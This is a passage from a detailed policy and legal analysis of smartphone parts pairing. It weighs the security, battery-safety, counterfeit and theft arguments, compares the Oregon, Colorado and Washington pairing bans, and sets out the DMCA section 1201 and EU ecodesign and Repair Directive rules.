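Pairing screens does not necessarily solve the problem, because a microcontroller on the line could let the genuine chip answer an identity check and then alter the touches that came afterwards. Comparing serial numbers would do even less. Encrypting all communication between the part and the phone would help, as in Apple's design for Touch ID. Apple's penalty for third-party displays, turning off True Tone, had no bearing on this threat, because an iPhone with an unknown screen still lets its owner type a passcode on it.

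When a fingerprint or face sensor is replaced, the phone can disable the new one and fall back on the passcode, as iPhones did once Apple had fixed Error 53. The owner could then approve the new sensor by entering the passcode, after which the phone and sensor would set up a new key. The phone should also check that the sensor is genuine, because an owner can't tell a rigged sensor from a good one.

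### Batteries and safety

Badly made lithium batteries can overheat or catch fire, and the argument for pairing is that a phone should detect such a battery before that happens. There is little evidence that pairing reduces this danger, partly because much of the evidence on unsafe accessories concerns chargers. Shwartz and colleagues cite an investigation in which Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety testing company, obtained 400 iPhone chargers from eight countries and found substandard hardware in nearly all of them. Chargers stay outside the phone, so pairing its internal parts wouldn't have caught any of them.

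Checking a battery's identity is also a poor way to judge its condition. A genuine battery that is old, swollen or damaged would still pass a cryptographic check, while a well-made battery from another company would fail. For safety, a phone would do better to monitor temperature, voltage and capacity, and to limit charging or shut down when a reading is dangerous. It could do this with any battery that reports those readings.

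Hiding a swapped battery's health data, as the iPhone 14 did, if anything makes the phone less safe, because a low reading might have led the owner to replace a failing battery.

One reasonable argument for tracking individual batteries is that pulling a glued one out of a phone can damage the battery, so the next owner has an interest in knowing that someone has moved it. An entry in the repair history provides that information while letting the battery work normally.

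### Counterfeit parts

Parts pairing is best suited to detecting counterfeits, which are parts falsely presented as the manufacturer's own. Buyers can rarely tell them from genuine parts, but a phone can detect them by checking a certificate.

It is harder to say how common counterfeit parts are inside phones. In a 2016 lawsuit, Apple said that it had bought well over 100 iPhones, chargers and cables that Amazon sellers described as genuine, and that almost 90 percent were counterfeit. Shwartz and colleagues concluded from this and the charger study that a phone repaired outside the manufacturer's own shops probably contains counterfeit components. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Apple was a party to the lawsuit, and the products weren't chosen as a sample of repair parts. Many independent shops also fit original parts or openly sell aftermarket ones, which aren't counterfeit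 if they carry their own maker's name.

A label in the phone's settings is enough to expose a counterfeit. A customer who paid for an original screen and sees it labelled "Unknown" can ask the shop for a refund. Removing features as well does nothing for someone who knowingly chose a cheaper screen. 9to5Mac similarly suggests that Apple could offer a fast, free and reliable way to verify a part and reset its pairing. It acknowledges that some people object even to verification, because the price difference between a genuine part and an aftermarket one can decide whether a repair is worth doing.

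Exposing counterfeits may even encourage theft. If labels make buyers more willing to pay for originals while the legal supply of used originals stays small, stolen parts become more valuable. In its evidence to Parliament, Apple described genuine parts on this market as taken from stolen phones, but they also come from phones that people have traded in, broken or given away. Letting refurbishers use parts from honestly acquired phones would push the price back down.

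### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, examined manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions in *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, and found "scant evidence" to support them. The commissioners were unanimous, according to AppleInsider's *FTC concludes manufacturer repair restrictions hurt consumers*.

The FTC held a workshop in July 2019, asked for public comments and empirical research, and based its conclusions mainly on the responses. It did not test batteries or try to break into phones, so the report doesn't prove that independent repair is safe. But manufacturers produced little data on injuries or breaches, even though they had every reason to do so and had been formally invited to submit it. The agency also found no empirical support for manufacturers' fears that faulty repairs by others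 would damage their reputations or make them liable.

The report covers repair restrictions in general, including glued-in parts, scarce spare parts and unavailable diagnostic software. It also predates the iPhone 15 and Apple's current pairing system. It can't be used to judge whether a particular check on a particular sensor is justified.

Grist's *Should customers be able to repair their devices* recounts that manufacturers had told lawmakers wider access to repair would create cybersecurity risks, infringe their intellectual property and do little to reduce electronic waste. Apple still makes the security argument, but Sustainable Brands' *Apple Begins to Support Consumers' Right to Repair* reports that it backed California's repair law in 2023. Apple then found ways to allow used parts it considered safe. Allowing those parts is a fairly good answer to the FTC, but it also implies that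 some of the earlier restrictions were stricter than safety required.

### What owners and repairers pay

The costs of pairing are easier to describe than to measure. Suppose a refurbisher buys ten identical phones, five with broken screens and five with dead logic boards. Without pairing, the refurbisher can move the five good screens to the phones with good boards and sell five working phones. If pairing makes the moved screens lose features, the refurbisher can buy five new screens, sell the phones at a discount, or scrap them. The five salvaged screens may then be worth almost nothing, even though they work.

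Marie Castelli of Back Market, an online store for refurbished devices, has called pairing "a very big threat on refurbishment" and on the cost of repairs, 9to5Mac reports. iFixit, which sells parts, has written that independent shops are struggling to compete in a market shaped by manufacturers' practices. Both companies are in a good position to know, but both have a commercial interest and neither provides measurements. There is no comparably solid figure for how much pairing adds to the price of a repair, how many working parts are shredded because of it, or how much business it takes from independent shops.

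The better evidence is of lost functions. iFixit's tests show exactly what stopped working after a part was swapped, and anyone with two phones can repeat them, but they don't show how many customers paid more as a result. An owner may not care about losing True Tone but probably will care about losing Face ID. 9to5Mac notes that replacing the screen on an iPhone 13 was enough to disable Face ID, and screens are among the parts people break most often.

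The FTC warned that repair restrictions may fall more heavily on lower-income communities and communities of color, and noted that many Black-owned small businesses work in repair and maintenance. It was discussing repair restrictions as a whole, and the share of these effects due to parts pairing is unknown.

Manufacturers earn money from repairs and from new phones, so their estimates of the benefits are suspect too. Anisha Bhatia, an analyst at GlobalData, said Apple's 2024 policy was a win for repair but let the company keep control of repair revenues. The MP Kit Malthouse suggested that Apple gains when victims replace stolen phones, which Davis rejected. The London police put the cost of replacing the city's stolen phones at around £50 million for 2024. Comparing it with the cost of repairs would be misleading, even if someone had measured that cost, because the police figure measures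 losses from theft rather than savings from pairing.

Apple may have accidentally made it possible to study the cost of pairing properly. Its September 2024 update made used parts workable in the iPhone 15 but left used parts for the iPhone 14 restricted. If pairing had been expensive, used iPhone 15 screens should have risen in price relative to used iPhone 14 screens, and repairs with used parts should have become more common. A repair chain or a large parts marketplace would have the sales records to check this.

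### One particular part or any genuine part

Suppose one person owns two identical iPhones, neither stolen, and swaps all the parts between them. Every part is still genuine, but none is in its original phone.

A genuine part is still genuine after it moves to another phone, so a certificate check that works in any phone of that model is enough to block counterfeits. The same check is enough for battery safety, except that a battery may have been damaged during removal. Neither purpose justifies rejecting a genuine part just because it came from another phone.

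Theft is less straightforward. To check whether a part is stolen, the phone has to identify the individual part, so a certificate proving only that Apple made it would not be enough. But once the record shows that no one has reported the donor phone stolen, preventing theft is no reason to tie the part to its new phone or to withhold calibration from it.

The case for binding a part to one phone is strong only for biometric sensors. A phone should detect a replacement fingerprint reader, even a genuine one, because the owner may not have agreed to the swap. There is also some case for binding the touchscreen, because it handles the passcode, but only if the binding protects the data sent over the screen's connection and doesn't just compare serial numbers. In both cases, someone moving a part between two phones they own should be able to approve the swap and create a new binding, because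 the old one serves no security purpose once the owner has agreed to the change.

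## How the American bans on parts pairing work

Laws in Oregon, Colorado and Washington restrict parts pairing but don't ban it outright. A manufacturer can still give every component an identifier and record which device it belongs in, but it may not use pairing to block a working part, make the product worse or show the owner misleading warnings. Colorado and Washington, but not Oregon, make an exception for some biometric sensors, where the security case for pairing is strongest.

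### Pairing stays legal

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) passed in March, and Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) in May. Both acts define parts pairing broadly, as a manufacturer's use of software "to identify component parts through a unique identifier". This definition is close to Apple's narrow use of the term, and it covers harmless identification. For example, listing a replaced battery in an iPhone's repair history counts as parts pairing under both acts, but it is legal.

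Lawyers sometimes define parts pairing by its worst effect. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a survey for in-house lawyers, defines it as using software locks to make replacement parts incompatible and reports that Oregon prohibits it. A manufacturer relying on that summary might not realize that it can keep its identifiers, certificates and factory records, as long as it doesn't use them for a forbidden purpose.

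The definition may be too narrow because it depends on a unique identifier. Suppose a printer maker puts the same secret code in all of its cartridges and programs its printers to reject any cartridge without it. Third-party cartridges would fail just as they would under pairing, but the maker could argue that a shared code doesn't uniquely identify any part. A court might read "unique identifier" more broadly, but none seems to have considered the question yet.

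### The three forbidden uses

The most important rule bars a manufacturer from using pairing to prevent or inhibit an owner or independent repair provider from installing an "otherwise functional" replacement part or getting it to work. Both acts expressly include parts that the manufacturer hasn't approved, so they protect third-party screens as well as used originals. This goes further than the policy Apple announced in 2024.

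Neither act defines "otherwise functional", and manufacturers will presumably argue over what it means. For example, a third-party display may show a good picture but report its brightness wrongly, so whether it is functional depends on which functions count.

Oregon also counts a shop as an independent repair provider only if it has a current certification of technical competence, such as the A+ certificate from the trade association CompTIA. An uncertified shop can't invoke the installation rule itself, but its customer can, as the device's owner.

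The next rule forbids manufacturers from using pairing to reduce a product's functionality or performance, no matter who made the repair. A phone that runs on a new battery but hides the battery's health data because it doesn't recognize the part would be a fairly clear violation.

The acts also forbid misleading alerts about unidentified parts. Oregon's ban covers only misleading alerts "which the owner cannot immediately dismiss". Colorado forbids misleading alerts "particularly if" the owner can't dismiss them immediately, which suggests that its ban also covers those the owner can.

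Truthful warnings are legal in both states. Apple's "Unknown" label is accurate for a third-party display but less accurate for an Apple display not yet linked to the phone. Both states also require independent shops to tell customers before a repair whether they use third-party parts, so an honest shop's customer should know about the part before the phone shows a warning.

All three rules apply only if the manufacturer uses pairing to cause the prohibited effect. If a phone reads a display's identifier, fails to recognize it and turns off True Tone, the manufacturer has used pairing to reduce functionality. If the phone treats every display alike but True Tone looks poor because nobody measured that display at a factory, pairing isn't the cause. The two causes can produce identical results, as they did in iFixit's screen swaps, so anyone bringing a case would probably need the manufacturer's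 code or internal documents to tell them apart.

### Which products the bans cover

The pairing bans apply only to new products. Oregon's ban covers products first made, and first sold or used in the state, after January 1, 2025. Colorado's date is a year later. These dates most naturally refer to the model, not the individual unit. An iPhone 16 assembled in 2026 would then fall outside both bans, because Apple launched that model in September 2024. The iPhones 12, 14 and 15, the source of most of the evidence against pairing, would also fall outside them.

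Oregon's act has another delay in its definitions. The pairing ban covers only "consumer electronic equipment", and a product counts as that only once a year has passed since it was first made and first sold or used in the state. A phone released in September 2026 would thus seem to escape the ban until September 2027. Colorado's act has no such delay. The Oregon legislature's own summary, Brennan's *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary* (2024), doesn't mention the delay. It makes some sense for spare parts, which a manufacturer may need time to stock, but much less for pairing, since the software that rejects a part is ready on the day the phone goes on sale.

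The biggest difference is in who uses the product. Oregon covers electronics generally used for personal, family or household purposes. Colorado covers any hardware that depends on digital electronics, unless an exemption applies, which brings in office and restaurant equipment and possibly AI accelerators. (A later bill to add an exemption failed.)

Both acts exempt motor vehicles, medical devices, game consoles, power tools and several kinds of energy equipment. Other exemptions include electric toothbrushes in Oregon, and fire alarms, electronic door keypads and electric car chargers in Colorado. Colorado regulates farm machines and powered wheelchairs separately, and lets their makers release the means to reset security locks through "secure release systems". Oregon added electric wheelchairs to its act through the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 550* (2025), according to the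 *Oregon Right to Repair Summary*.

### Fingerprints, overheating and theft

Colorado allows pairing for "standalone biometric components" used for authentication, unless they are bundled into commonly replaced parts such as screens, keyboards, ports or batteries. The exception fits a separate fingerprint reader well, but it fits the iPhone's front camera assembly less well because that assembly both scans faces and takes ordinary photographs. Apple could argue that the assembly is standalone because it is separate from the screen. A repairer could answer that it is more than a biometric component because people also use it for video calls.

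Oregon's act has no biometric exception. The omission was probably deliberate, because Brennan lists biometric identification among the issues that a House committee discussed. Under Apple's policy, Face ID may stay off if the front camera is a third-party part. That policy is hard to reconcile with the act's text for the iPhone 17, which went on sale more than a year ago, in September 2025. Apple's best defense may be that a camera is not "otherwise functional" if it can't produce correctly signed face data. The lack of an exception makes Oregon's act weaker on security.

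Oregon allows manufacturers to use pairing to reduce a battery's functionality "if a thermal event occurs", meaning if the battery overheats or catches fire. The exception is sensible because it depends on how the battery behaves rather than who made it. Colorado has no equivalent, but a phone that slows charging whenever any battery gets hot doesn't need an exception, because it isn't using pairing.

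Neither state requires manufacturers to supply tools that would override an anti-theft measure the owner has set, but how this applies to parts from locked phones is less clear. The exceptions limit what a manufacturer must hand over, but they don't expressly permit it to withhold calibration from a working part. Apple would presumably argue that requiring it to calibrate locked parts amounts to requiring it to override the lock. A refurbisher might reply that the previous owner never chose to lock the display, since the lock on parts comes automatically with Find My. Apple probably has the better argument, because its lock follows from a setting on the owner's account, but the laws don't settle the question.

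### What Washington bans

Law firms disagree about which states restrict parts pairing. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the ‘Right to Repair’ Landscape in 2026* (June 2026) names Colorado and Oregon and describes Washington's law only as "comparable". About eight weeks later, Faegre Drinker named Oregon and Washington but not Colorado. Consumer Reports counts all three in *Washington Governor signs key digital right to repair bill into law*.

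The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) shows that Consumer Reports is right. It uses the same definition of parts pairing as Oregon's act and forbids the same three uses, in almost the same words. The ban covers products first made, and first sold or used in the state, after January 1, 2026. Some of the confusion may come from official summaries such as the legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1483* (2025), which mentions only that manufacturers may not use pairing "in certain ways".

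Washington's law borrowed from the earlier laws in Oregon and Colorado. Like Oregon's, it covers only goods for personal, family or household use and forbids misleading alerts only if the owner can't dismiss them immediately. Its exception for biometric parts is nearly identical to Colorado's. Its delay is 180 days, compared with a year in Oregon.

| | Oregon | Colorado | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
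| Products covered | Electronics for personal, family or household use | Any hardware that depends on digital electronics | Electronics for personal, family or household use |
| Pairing ban covers products first made after | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Delay after first sale | One year | None | 180 days |
| Blocking a working part | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Reducing function | Banned | Banned | Banned |
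| Misleading warnings | Banned if the owner can't dismiss them immediately | Banned, "particularly if" the owner can't dismiss them | Banned if the owner can't dismiss them immediately |
| Repair records | Not mentioned, but not banned | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned, but not banned |
| Standalone biometric parts | No exception | Pairing allowed | Pairing allowed |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general, for violations from July 1, 2027 | Attorney general, district attorneys, injured people and businesses | Attorney general |
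| Civil penalty | Up to $1,000 a day | Up to $20,000 per violation | No amount in the act itself |

Oregon and Colorado exempt game consoles from their repair rules altogether. Washington's act says only that manufacturers need not supply parts, tools or documentation for consoles, so its ban on parts pairing, read literally, still applies to any console first made after the start of 2026. Legislators may not have intended this, but it would matter to anyone trying to fit a replacement component in a new console.

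Washington's act also stops applying if the manufacturer gives the owner an equivalent or better replacement product for free. A company could therefore leave a pairing lock in place and replace the phones of the few people who complain. That would satisfy those owners but not a refurbisher, who needs parts to work in hundreds of phones.

### The pairing tool is a repair tool

The bans would achieve less if manufacturers could withhold the software needed to complete a repair. Oregon requires a manufacturer to share with owners and independent repair providers any tool that it makes available to its authorized shops. The law defines tools as both software and hardware, including any mechanism that "provisions, programs or pairs, a new part", and anything that calibrates the product or is otherwise needed to make it fully functional again. A manufacturer therefore can't withhold its pairing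 software by classifying it as a security system.

The manufacturer must provide these tools free and without impeding access, though it may charge the actual cost of preparing and shipping a physical tool. Apple's old requirement to contact its staff with an invoice would probably break Oregon's rule if authorized shops could pair parts without that step.

The duty to share tools also covers older products than the ban on pairing. In Oregon, it covers phones first made since July 2021 and most other consumer electronics first made since July 2015. The pairing ban doesn't cover an iPhone 14, but the phone's owner is entitled to any pairing tool that Apple gives to authorized shops. That tool may be all the owner needs to install a used original part. If the tool won't pair a third-party part, the duty to share it doesn't help, because blocking such parts is still legal on a phone that old.

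A manufacturer might argue that the word "new" in the definition means it needn't share a tool for pairing used parts. That argument would be weak, because the rest of the definition covers anything needed to restore full function, and the act defines a part as a new or used component. Washington avoided the problem by dropping the word, so its definition refers to software that can "pair a part".

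Oregon's law has a more serious gap. Manufacturers must share only the tools they give to authorized shops, and a manufacturer that has such shops doesn't count as one itself. Such a manufacturer may therefore be able to keep a tool private by using it only in its own stores or repair centers. Colorado and Washington require manufacturers to share tools intended for repair, whoever else has them.

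Apple's Repair Assistant probably satisfies the duty for the parts it supports, because it is free and any owner can run it. The duty will be harder to apply once Apple stops running the servers for an old model. Oregon excuses manufacturers from supplying parts that they no longer make, and Washington excuses them from supplying parts and physical tools that they no longer have. Neither exception mentions software, but Oregon's rule may not require a manufacturer to share software that it has also withdrawn from its authorized shops.

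### A third-party display in three states

Suppose a phone model goes on sale in all three states in March 2026. In April 2027, one owner in each state fits a third-party display that works properly. By then the delays in Oregon and Washington have ended, and the pairing ban applies in all three.

If the phone only records the change, the manufacturer has not broken the law. Colorado expressly permits manufacturers to use pairing to record and display information about repairs. Oregon's and Washington's laws don't mention such records, and keeping them is not among the uses of pairing they forbid.

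A notice that the display comes from another company is also legal in all three states, since it is true. If the notice warns that the display may damage the phone, without evidence that it does, it is probably illegal in Colorado, however easily the owner can remove it. In Oregon and Washington, the manufacturer has a defense for the same warning if one tap removes it for good. If it comes back several days later, as Apple's notices do, the owner could argue that nobody can really dismiss it.

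Manufacturers are most likely to break the rule against reducing function. The phone is not allowed to turn off True Tone or automatic brightness merely because it doesn't recognize the display. It can legally run those features with default settings, even if the picture is worse, because the cause is then missing data and not pairing. Apple's former practice of disabling True Tone on third-party displays falls between these cases, since the calibration data was missing but Apple chose to turn the feature off. That would be hard to defend on a new phone in any of the three states. Letting owners turn the feature on, as Apple later promised, looks much safer.

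If the phone won't start or the screen stays blank, the manufacturer has clearly violated all three laws. Its only real argument would be that the display wasn't functional to begin with.

The biometric exceptions in Colorado and Washington don't cover a fingerprint reader under the screen, because it comes bundled with a commonly replaced part. The manufacturer therefore can't reject the whole display because of the reader. Interpreted strictly, the laws also stop it from disabling the reader alone, even though an unfamiliar fingerprint sensor warrants caution. The exceptions were probably written this way to stop manufacturers from using a small sensor to control an expensive screen. They might have done this better by allowing a phone to disable the sensor's authentication function until the owner approves the repair.

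The three owners would also have different remedies. The owner in Colorado could sue, and so could a repair shop that lost business. The owner in Washington could only complain to the attorney general. In Oregon, even the attorney general couldn't seek a penalty in April 2027, because the state's enforcement powers cover only violations on or after July 1 of that year.

A real test may come sooner from Apple's rule for the iPhone 18 Pro, which keeps a replaced camera off until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. Colorado's pairing ban has covered this model since it went on sale. Apple can argue that a free step open to everyone doesn't inhibit a repair, which is reasonable for genuine cameras. But that step may not help someone with a third-party camera, and if restoring the phone doesn't help either, the rule looks very much like the first practice Colorado forbids.

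### States that require parts but allow pairing

Faegre Drinker counts 13 states with some kind of repair law in July 2026. Nine cover consumer electronics, and the others cover only cars or wheelchairs. Techdirt's count of eight is lower partly because it leaves out Connecticut and Kansas. Six states besides the three with pairing bans require manufacturers of consumer electronics to supply parts, tools and documentation.

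| State | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Penalties and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Parts for three years after production ends, or seven for products over $100 | Attorney general and local prosecutors | $1,000 to $5,000 a day |
| Connecticut | Electronics and major appliances, including game consoles, from July 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Parts for three or five years, depending on price |
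| Kansas | Equipment made for sale in the state from July 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Court orders only; maker may refund or replace instead |
| Minnesota | Products made since July 1, 2021 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| New York | Products made after July 1, 2023 | Attorney general; authorized repair providers in limited cases | $500 per violation |
| Texas | In force since September 1, 2026, but makers have a year from a product's first sale | Attorney general, after 30 days' notice | Maker may refund or replace instead |

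These entries deserve some caution because they come mainly from Faegre Drinker. The firm omits Colorado's pairing ban and contradicts the statutes by reporting that Oregon exempts cell phones and that Colorado has no civil penalties. The Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), written for repair shops, supports the dates for Texas, Connecticut and Kansas and confirms that only those states' attorneys general can enforce the laws.

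In these six states, a manufacturer may have to sell a shop the display but can still program the phone to reject a cheaper one. Texas goes further by letting manufacturers require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part or tool works, according to the Tech Care Association. An Apple-style system is therefore legal in Texas even if the server rejects a part. Maryland's law on powered wheelchairs, by contrast, requires software tools to work without an internet connection or the manufacturer's authorization, according to Faegre Drinker.

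Manufacturers usually sell the same phone in every state, so the stricter laws may affect buyers elsewhere. But a phone's software can behave differently by location, so a company could comply in only three states if the savings justified the effort.

Congress could set one rule for the whole country. According to Morgan Lewis, the Fair Repair Act, introduced in February 2026, would cover digital electronics and aims to prohibit restrictive practices such as parts pairing. Congress had passed no general repair law by July 2026, and the bill that had advanced furthest dealt with cars.

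### Why repairers can't simply break the lock

State repair laws impose duties on manufacturers, but they don't authorize a repairer to break a lock that a manufacturer has illegally left in place. Federal law may forbid breaking it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a phone's software is usually such a work.

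A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), explains that circumvention can violate section 1201 even if nobody copies or modifies the work. A repairer who alters a phone's firmware so that it accepts a new screen may therefore break the law even if the repair itself is lawful. Rewriting an identifier stored in the screen's memory chip is less risky because it may not give access to protected software, but that depends on how the device works.

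Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from Section 1201's ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. There is already an exemption for repairing consumer devices, but its help is limited because these exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately forbids making or selling circumvention tools, and the Librarian can't lift that ban, so a shop may be allowed to bypass a lock but unable to buy the program that does it.

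An exemption lets repairers bypass a pairing check, but it doesn't supply missing keys or data. Only the original sensor and the Secure Enclave hold the shared key for Touch ID, so permission to bypass the check doesn't enable a repairer to pair another sensor. When a part is bound by strong cryptography, requiring the manufacturer to share its pairing tool helps repairers much more than letting them bypass the check.

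The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. On October 28, 2026, it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing all but the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must argue for it again as if it were new. The Tech Care Association confirms that the exemption for consumer devices is among those the office plans to renew.

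The office sorted the remaining proposals into ten classes, and repair of computer programs is Class 8. Supporters of new or broader exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. For ordinary phone repair, the most likely outcome is therefore three more years of the current rules, which let repairers break some locks but leave them to find their own way to do it.

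### Enforcement so far

Oregon's penalties come late and are modest. The attorney general can act only after a consumer complains, and can ask a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1,000 for each day of a violation. A year-long violation would cost at most $365,000, which is little money for a large phone maker. The injunction is the more serious threat because it could force a company to change its software.

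Colorado's penalties can grow much faster than Oregon's. The Colorado Revised Statutes make any violation of the repair law a deceptive trade practice (*C.R.S. Section 6-1-105*). Under *C.R.S. Section 6-1-112*, the attorney general or a district attorney can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction counts separately. Nineteen affected phones could therefore cost a manufacturer more than a year-long violation in Oregon.

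People and businesses in Colorado can also sue for themselves under C.R.S. Section 6-1-113. A successful plaintiff receives actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. If the plaintiff proves bad faith by clear and convincing evidence, the court can triple the actual damages. The $500 minimum is useful in a pairing case because the loss of a feature like True Tone is hard to put a dollar value on. The minimum doesn't apply to class actions, so a class would have to prove its actual losses.

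Oregon's 2024 act required the attorney general to report to legislators by December 31, 2025, on the complaints received over the previous two years, which should provide some official evidence of how the law is working. It is unclear whether the attorney general has published that report, and Senate Bill 550 amended the section that requires it. The original section covered only complaints about manufacturers that refused to provide parts, tools or documentation, so the figures might not have included complaints about phones that rejected working screens.

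No state had enforced its repair law by early September 2026, according to *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (Bode, 2026). The first lawsuits came from a private company, Acme Revival, which connects customers with electronics repairers. It sued three manufacturers in Colorado: Toast, which makes restaurant payment systems; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital camera equipment. Acme Revival alleges that they made parts, tools, manuals and software very difficult to obtain. It says it has received hundreds of requests to fix Toast devices and couldn't complete some of the repairs because Toast withheld what it needed. The lawsuits are about access to repair materials, not parts pairing.

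Acme Revival probably couldn't have brought these cases in Oregon or Washington. A restaurant's payment terminal is not generally a household product, and neither state lets a private company sue under its repair law. If a court rules on the pairing ban, the case will most likely also come from Colorado, where a repair shop whose part is rejected can sue without waiting for the attorney general.

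## How European Union law treats paired parts

A phone sold in the European Union may still need software pairing before a new display works fully. EU law mainly regulates who can get the pairing software, whereas the American bans regulate what a phone may do when it doesn't recognize a part. A newer directive and a rule on batteries come closer to the American approach, but the directive has a broad exception and the battery rule doesn't apply until February 2027.

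### Who gets the pairing software

The main rules for phones and tablets are in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023), which has applied since June 20, 2025. This ecodesign regulation sets conditions that products must meet before companies may sell them in the EU. Under the regulation, a part is "serialised" if it has a unique code paired to one device and its replacement needs software pairing to work fully. This is narrower than the American definition of parts pairing. For example, a battery isn't serialized if the phone lists it in its repair history but works fully with a new one without software pairing.

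The terms of access to pairing software are in an annex, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces. Professional repairers are entitled to the software for cameras, speakers, main microphones, charging ports, buttons and hinges. Both professional repairers and owners are entitled to it for displays, batteries and some back covers.

1. The shop registers with the manufacturer, which may ask only for proof of technical competence and liability insurance. The manufacturer has five working days to accept or refuse, and can't charge for registration.
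2. The phone's owner notifies the manufacturer of the repair and authorizes it, remotely if they prefer. The shop can do this for the owner with explicit written consent.
3. The manufacturer provides the software within three working days.
4. The shop fits the camera and pairs it.

Registration is a lighter check than the EU's vetting of people who carry out security-related repairs on cars. The manufacturer may require only registration and the owner's authorization before it provides access, so Apple's old requirement for a parts invoice would break the rule. It is less clear whether a manufacturer may charge for the software, which Oregon requires it to provide free.

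A refurbisher with many phones in stock can tolerate a delay of three working days, but a shop that replaces screens while customers wait cannot. Apple's Repair Assistant is much faster than the regulation requires.

The duty lasts for at least seven years after the manufacturer puts the last unit of the model on the market. If that happens in September 2029, repairers can get the model's pairing software until at least September 2036. This partly answers what happens when Apple stops running the servers for an old phone, a question the American laws leave unclear. After the seven years, anyone may republish repair manuals that the manufacturer has withdrawn, but not the pairing software.

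The regulation has no exception for biometric parts. It defines a front camera assembly as including the camera's related sensors, which seems to cover Apple's Face ID hardware. Logic boards and separate fingerprint readers are not on the regulation's list of parts, so manufacturers have no duty to provide pairing software for them. The regulation exempts phones designed for classified communications if they can detect physical tampering and are meant only for professionals.

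iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect* calls these rules on pairing "wishy-washy" because they don't ban it. iFixit also complains that they hinder self-repair by giving the software to professionals, but this is only partly right, since owners can get it for displays and batteries.

iFixit has a better complaint about the displays themselves. The original regulation listed them among the parts that someone with no repair experience must be able to replace with basic tools. It also listed them under a looser standard, which allows a repair that needs a workshop and some general repair knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025) treated the duplication as an error and kept the looser standard, with effect from June 2025. An owner can therefore demand both a new display and the software to pair it, but the manufacturer may design the phone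 so that few owners could fit the display at home.

### Used and third-party parts

It is unclear how far the access rule helps someone who fits a part from another source. The regulation defines a spare part as any separate part that can do the same or a similar job, and expressly includes used parts. On that reading, a manufacturer must provide the software for a display taken from a broken phone as well as for one it sold.

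A manufacturer could reply that the access rule covers only the spare parts that manufacturers must supply. It could also point to the regulation's review clause, which requires the Commission to consider whether repair with used or third-party parts needs further rules. That clause would be odd if the regulation already guaranteed such repairs. The argument is fairly strong for third-party parts but weaker for used originals, because the regulation mentions used parts in both the definition and the preamble.

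The manufacturer must give access to its pairing software, but that software may have no way to accept a third-party display. The rule does not clearly require the manufacturer to write a new tool that can.

Parts from locked phones are also a difficult case. The regulation lets the manufacturer ask for authorization from the owner of the device under repair. Apple's parts lock requires the account details of the donor phone's previous owner, who is usually someone else. A refurbisher could argue that this is an extra condition, which the regulation forbids. Apple would presumably answer that an anti-theft lock is separate from pairing. The regulation doesn't mention theft, so the refurbisher's argument is stronger than it would be under the American laws.

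The Commission must complete its review by September 20, 2027, and one of the questions is whether to prohibit serialized parts altogether.

### The Repair Directive and its exception

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024), often called the Repair Directive, comes closer to a ban. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede the repair of products it covers "unless justified by legitimate and objective factors". The only factor it lists is the protection of intellectual property.

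Under a separate sentence on parts, manufacturers must not stop independent repairers from using original, second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that comply with the law, including product safety and intellectual property law. This covers the third-party display that the phone regulation may leave out. It doesn't mention owners who do their own repairs, so they would have to rely on the general rule.

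The exception could leave the rule with little effect, depending partly on whether it applies to this sentence. A repairer can argue that it doesn't, because the sentence has its own condition, that the part must be lawful. A manufacturer can argue that it does, because the sentence begins with "in particular" and so only illustrates the general rule, which includes the exception. The repairer's reading makes better sense of the text, since the condition about lawful parts would otherwise add little.

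The phone regulation doesn't obviously excuse manufacturers from the directive. It allows pairing as long as repairers get the software, and the directive leaves the specific requirements of the product regulations intact, so a manufacturer could argue that providing the software is enough. But it can obey both laws by providing the software and letting lawful third-party parts work.

Intellectual property is a weak justification for most pairing. The directive's preamble describes this part of the exception as a way to prevent unauthorized use of protected works. A phone's software is such a work, but fitting another company's display doesn't copy it. A manufacturer would have a better case if repairers had to modify the software to make the display work.

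Security and theft prevention could also be legitimate factors, since intellectual property is only an example, and Apple would presumably rely on them. But the factors must also be objective, which suggests that a general fear of bad repairs isn't enough. Manufacturers gave the FTC little evidence for such fears in 2021, and they might need more before a European court. They could probably justify checking a replacement face sensor, but turning off True Tone on an unfamiliar display would be much harder to defend.

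Phone makers don't appear to have explained publicly how they would use the exception. On the phone regulation, iFixit, a critic of the industry, reports that the industry persuaded EU regulators that people couldn't feasibly replace their own screens and that a waterproof phone couldn't have a replaceable battery. iFixit disputes both claims, saying that members of its community replace screens for the first time every day and that waterproof phones with replaceable batteries have existed since at least 2019.

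Right to Repair Europe (2026), a campaign coalition that includes iFixit, calls the directive one of the EU's biggest advances for repair. The coalition is more worried about the narrow scope and the price of parts than about the exception. Manufacturers must charge a reasonable price for parts that doesn't deter repair, but the directive doesn't define "reasonable".

### Covered products and national laws

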